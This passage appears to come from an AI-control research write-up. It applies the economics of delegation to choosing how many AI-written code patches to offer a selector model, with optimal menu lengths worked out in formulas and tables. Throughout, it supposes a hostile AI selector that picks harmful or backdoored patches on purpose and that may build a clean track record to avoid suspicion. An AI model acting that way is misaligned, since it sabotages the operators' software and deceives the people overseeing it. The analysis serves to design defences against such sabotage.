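| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap adds little to the benefit of letting the manager choose. At b = 0.3, giving the manager full freedom is worse than giving none, but a capped manager is still useful. At b = 0.5, the best cap is so low that letting the manager choose is worth nothing. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition for the best cap and confirms that a larger bias lowers it.

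Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, were the first to calculate the best set of options for this kind of problem, and found that when the two sides disagree enough, the best rule can skip intermediate decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

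### Short lists of options

A menu of patches is a list of separate items, so it is closer to the model in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009). Suppose the right amount is 0, $500,000 or $1 million, each equally likely, and the owner offers exactly those three. A manager who wants $200,000 too much will still choose correctly every time, because the options are too far apart for the bias to change the choice. When the right amount is 0, for example, the manager wants $200,000, which is closer to 0 than to $500,000.

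If the bias grows to $300,000, the manager picks the next option up whenever there is one, and the average loss is 0.167. The owner can reduce the loss to about 0.002 by changing the options to roughly $33,000, $567,000 and $1,033,000. The manager is then indifferent between the intended option and the next one up, and by assumption picks the lower one. The top option is more than the owner would ever want to spend, but setting it that high discourages the manager from choosing it too often. Anesi and Seidmann prove that the best lists can include such an option, and that a large enough rise in bias shortens the list.

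The owner can space the options this precisely only if they know both the bias and what each option is worth. Eight patches sampled from a proposer aren't spaced this way.

### Agents who search for options

In other models of delegation, the agent finds the options. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) considers a principal who sets rules for which projects are allowed and can check the one the agent picks, but never learns what else was available. The principal does best by forbidding some good projects, in the hope that the agent will pick a better one.

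Armstrong and Vickers give company mergers as an example. Suppose one merger would raise profits by $10 million and cost consumers $2 million, while another would raise profits by $5 million and save consumers $5 million. A regulator who allows any merger with a positive total gain will get the first, worth $8 million overall, because the company prefers it. Banning mergers that hurt consumers leaves only the second, worth $10 million. But if the second isn't available, the ban leaves the regulator with no gain. If the first merger is always available, the ban is worthwhile only if the second is available more than 80% of the time.

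Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a principal loses by relying on such an agent. The agent draws n candidates at random and proposes one, and the principal accepts it only if its value to the principal meets a threshold. With the right threshold, the principal gets on average at least half the value of the best candidate, however different the agent's tastes are.

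The proof sets the bar at the median value of the best candidate. About half the time, at least one candidate clears the bar and the agent has to propose one that does, so the principal gets on average at least half the value of the bar. The agent can pass over an outstanding candidate only if another also clears the bar, and at least half the time no other does, so the principal also gets at least half of the expected value above the bar. The full proof also handles cases where several candidates have exactly the median value. If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, the guarantee rises from half to about 63% of the best candidate's expected value.

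The result can be much better than half. Suppose each of eight patches has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the best of them averages 0.89. If the principal accepts only patches worth at least 0.76, at least one will qualify 89% of the time. The principal then gets an average of at least 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68, even if the agent always picks the worst acceptable patch. With 16 patches and a minimum of 0.84, the average is at least 0.79. A principal who can check values should therefore want a long list.

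This model assumes that the agent never prefers rejection to acceptance, but a saboteur might. Operators can deal with this by testing every patch themselves and making the selector choose from those that pass. This works only if they can measure what matters, and tests can miss a security hole.

Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study a principal who can't check what the options are worth and can only decide beforehand which to allow. Suppose each of eight options independently has a one in eight chance of being worth about 1 and is otherwise worthless. At least one is good 66% of the time. But if the agent has a fixed ranking of the options and favours each over the next by more than either could be worth, it will pick its favourite regardless of quality. The principal then gets a good option only 12.5% of the time. Removing favourites from the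 menu doesn't help, because the agent picks the next option in its ranking.

Even so, a simple rule can do fairly well. If the principal knows how strongly the agent is biased towards each option, and the options' values are independent, banning every option above a suitable level of bias achieves at least a third of what the best possible list would. A firm that doesn't trust its engineers to economise can do this by setting a price limit on equipment. Operators could similarly ban patches that touch the refund code, if they thought a hostile selector would most want to change that code.

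In practice, checking is often possible but expensive. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a model in which the principal pays to inspect an option and the agent may lie about it when inspection is unlikely. In this model, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of what a fully informed principal would get.

### The rule of k names

Many institutions fill posts using a procedure that closely resembles menu restriction. Under the *rule of k names*, a committee votes to choose a list of k candidates, and one person from outside the committee appoints someone from the list. In *On the rule of k names*, Barberà and Coelho (2010) trace the method back to the distant past and find variants still in use in many countries.

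The length of the list determines how the committee and the chooser share power. Suppose a united committee ranks five candidates A, B, C, D and E, from best to worst, and the chooser ranks them in the opposite order. If the list has one name, the committee appoints A. If it has two, the committee's best list is A and B, and the chooser takes B. The committee gets C with a list of three and E with a list of all five. Each extra name moves the outcome one place down the committee's ranking.

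If their rankings are less opposed, the committee can do better by filling the rest of the list with candidates the chooser likes less than the one the committee wants. Suppose the chooser's order is C, A, D, B, E and k = 3. If the committee lists A, B and E, the chooser will take A, because it prefers A to the other two. In general, the committee can secure any candidate except the k − 1 that the chooser likes least, so a list of k names gives the chooser a veto over those k − 1.

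Padding the menu would be a poor tactic against a hostile selector. A committee pads its list with candidates it expects the chooser to reject, but a selector that wants to do harm would pick exactly the patches an honest one would reject. The proposer also doesn't plan its menu around the selector's preferences, so the result is closer to the list of a committee that writes down names as they come to mind.

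Members of real committees may disagree with each other. *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers* (Barberà and Coelho, 2017) studies how power also depends on the number of candidates each member may vote for. The simplest implication for menus is that length matters a great deal only if the proposer might list something the operators would never want.

### A calculation for menus of patches

A simple model can put numbers on this trade-off. Suppose each item on a menu is good with probability g and harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and the selector is hostile with probability h. A good patch is worth 1, and a harmful one costs H. An honest selector picks a good item if there is one and otherwise answers "none of these". A hostile one picks a harmful item if there is one and otherwise does nothing useful. The average value of a menu of n items is then

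V(n) = (1 − h)[1 − (1 − g)ⁿ] − hH[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

The first part is coverage multiplied by the chance that the selector is honest. The second is the chance of a harmful item, multiplied by the damage it would do and by the chance that the selector is hostile.

Adding one more item to a menu of n helps only if none of the first n is good and the new one is. It does extra harm only if none of the first n is harmful and the new one is. The extra item is therefore worthwhile as long as

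(1 − h)g(1 − g)ⁿ > hHp(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose g is 0.2, h is 0.1, H is 100, and one item in 1,000 is harmful. The fourteenth item then adds an expected benefit of 0.00990 and an expected harm of 0.00987, so it is barely worth including. The fifteenth adds an expected benefit of 0.0079 and an expected harm of 0.0099, so the best length is 14. The table gives the best length for other harm rates and other levels of doubt about the selector.

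| Share of items that are harmful | Selector hostile with probability 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3 | No menu |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | No menu | No menu |

Each extra item adds 80% as much benefit as the one before it, so the added benefit falls by a factor of ten over about ten items. Making harmful items ten times as common, or the harm ten times as severe, therefore usually shortens the best menu by about ten items. For example, if a back door appears once in a million patches but does 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the best length is 13. The best length is almost the same when the harm is 1,000 times as common and a thousandth as severe.

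"No menu" means that even a one-item menu does more harm than good on average. With a 10% chance of a hostile selector, this happens once more than 1.8% of items are harmful. If one item in ten is harmful and the operators must use a menu, a single item is the least bad choice, but it still loses 0.82 of a success per task, so leaving the bugs unfixed would be better.

A somewhat untrustworthy selector can still be better than none. If one item in 100 is harmful and software automatically applies the proposer's first patch, the average value is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If a selector chooses from a menu of three instead, the average value is +0.14, because the selector is honest nine times in ten and then rejects harmful patches.

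A menu that is somewhat too short gives up little value. With one harmful item in 1,000, a menu of eight is worth 0.67 and a menu of 14 is worth 0.72. But if the true rate is one in 100, the menu of eight loses 0.02 on average and the menu of 14 loses 0.45. Operators who are unsure of the harm rate should therefore choose a shorter menu than their best estimate suggests.

### What the calculation leaves out

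Real patches resemble one another, so extra items add less coverage than the formula predicts. On GPT-5.4 nano's menus, the second eight patches covered only one more bug in 500. If there is a 10% chance that the selector is hostile and one harmful patch offsets 100 successes, adding those eight would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one patch in 44,000 were harmful, assuming harmful patches still occur independently.

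The honest selector in the model never makes mistakes. If it picked a harmful item on 10% of the menus that contained one, the total risk would nearly double, and the best menu length when one item in 1,000 is harmful would fall from 14 to about 11.

The rule of adding items until the next one does more harm than good also fails when harmful items are more common than good ones. Suppose 30% of patches have a flaw that does only twice as much harm as a success does good. A hostile selector will find a flawed patch on almost any menu of reasonable length, so extra items add little harm while still helping an honest selector. Under the model, a longer menu is then better, but if flaws that common did serious harm, it would be best to have no menu at all.

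An average over honest and hostile selectors also hides how concentrated the losses would be. The same selector works on every menu, so a 10% chance of hostility is a 10% chance that every pick is hostile. With 10,000 menus of 14 patches a day and one harmful patch in 1,000, there is a 90% chance of about 9,560 good patches a day and a 10% chance of about 139 harmful ones a day until somebody notices. A company that couldn't survive the second outcome should use a shorter menu than the average suggests. The calculation also treats each menu separately, so it leaves out harm from combinations of patches, which would favour shorter menus too.

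### How far the economics carries over

The manager in the standard example has a modest, known bias but still wants to spend more when the project warrants more, so the owner can use the manager's knowledge and correct for the bias. An AI selector's aims, however, may be unknown, and a hostile selector would use its knowledge against the operators.

Uncertainty about the size of a bias is fairly easy to handle. If the owner must set one cap for managers with different biases, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no bias is larger than the cap. If 90% of managers are unbiased and 10% want 0.3 too much, the best cap is about 0.905. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that a single cap for everyone is the best possible rule when the owner's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

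The rule changes more if some managers are hostile. Suppose 90% of managers want exactly what the owner wants, and 10% want to make the owner's loss as large as possible. The owner should set a minimum as well as a maximum, because a hostile manager who faced only a maximum would spend nothing on a project that needs $1 million. The best range centred on $500,000 runs from about $240,000 to $760,000. If half the managers were hostile, the owner should allow no discretion.

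The owner in these examples also knows what every option means. Anyone can see that $900,000 is less than $1 million, but a proposer that writes eight patches may not know which one has a security hole. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, the principal can't observe the options' values either, but still knows how strongly the agent favours each one. Operators may know neither the value of a patch nor why a selector would want it. They can limit only what they can measure, such as a patch's length or the files it changes, and hope that these are related to the danger.

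In the workplaces that economists describe, an owner can always overrule an employee afterwards, and employees who expect this may hold back what they know. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, find that an owner who can't commit firmly to accepting an employee's choices does best with a short list of separate options. Their example is a university dean who lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior one, and nothing else. Software that always applies the selected patch makes the commitment automatically, so operators don't need to shorten the menu for this reason.

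The hardest number to estimate is the probability that the selector is hostile. Some economic models let the principal learn from repeated dealings with an agent, including one by Hajiaghayi and Shin that covers agents who plan ahead. The principal in their model learns how good the available options usually are, which operators could also learn from labelled menus. A record of good picks is weaker evidence about hostility, because a patient hostile selector could build one too. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, raising the estimated probability of hostility from 1% to 50% cuts the best menu from 24 items to four.
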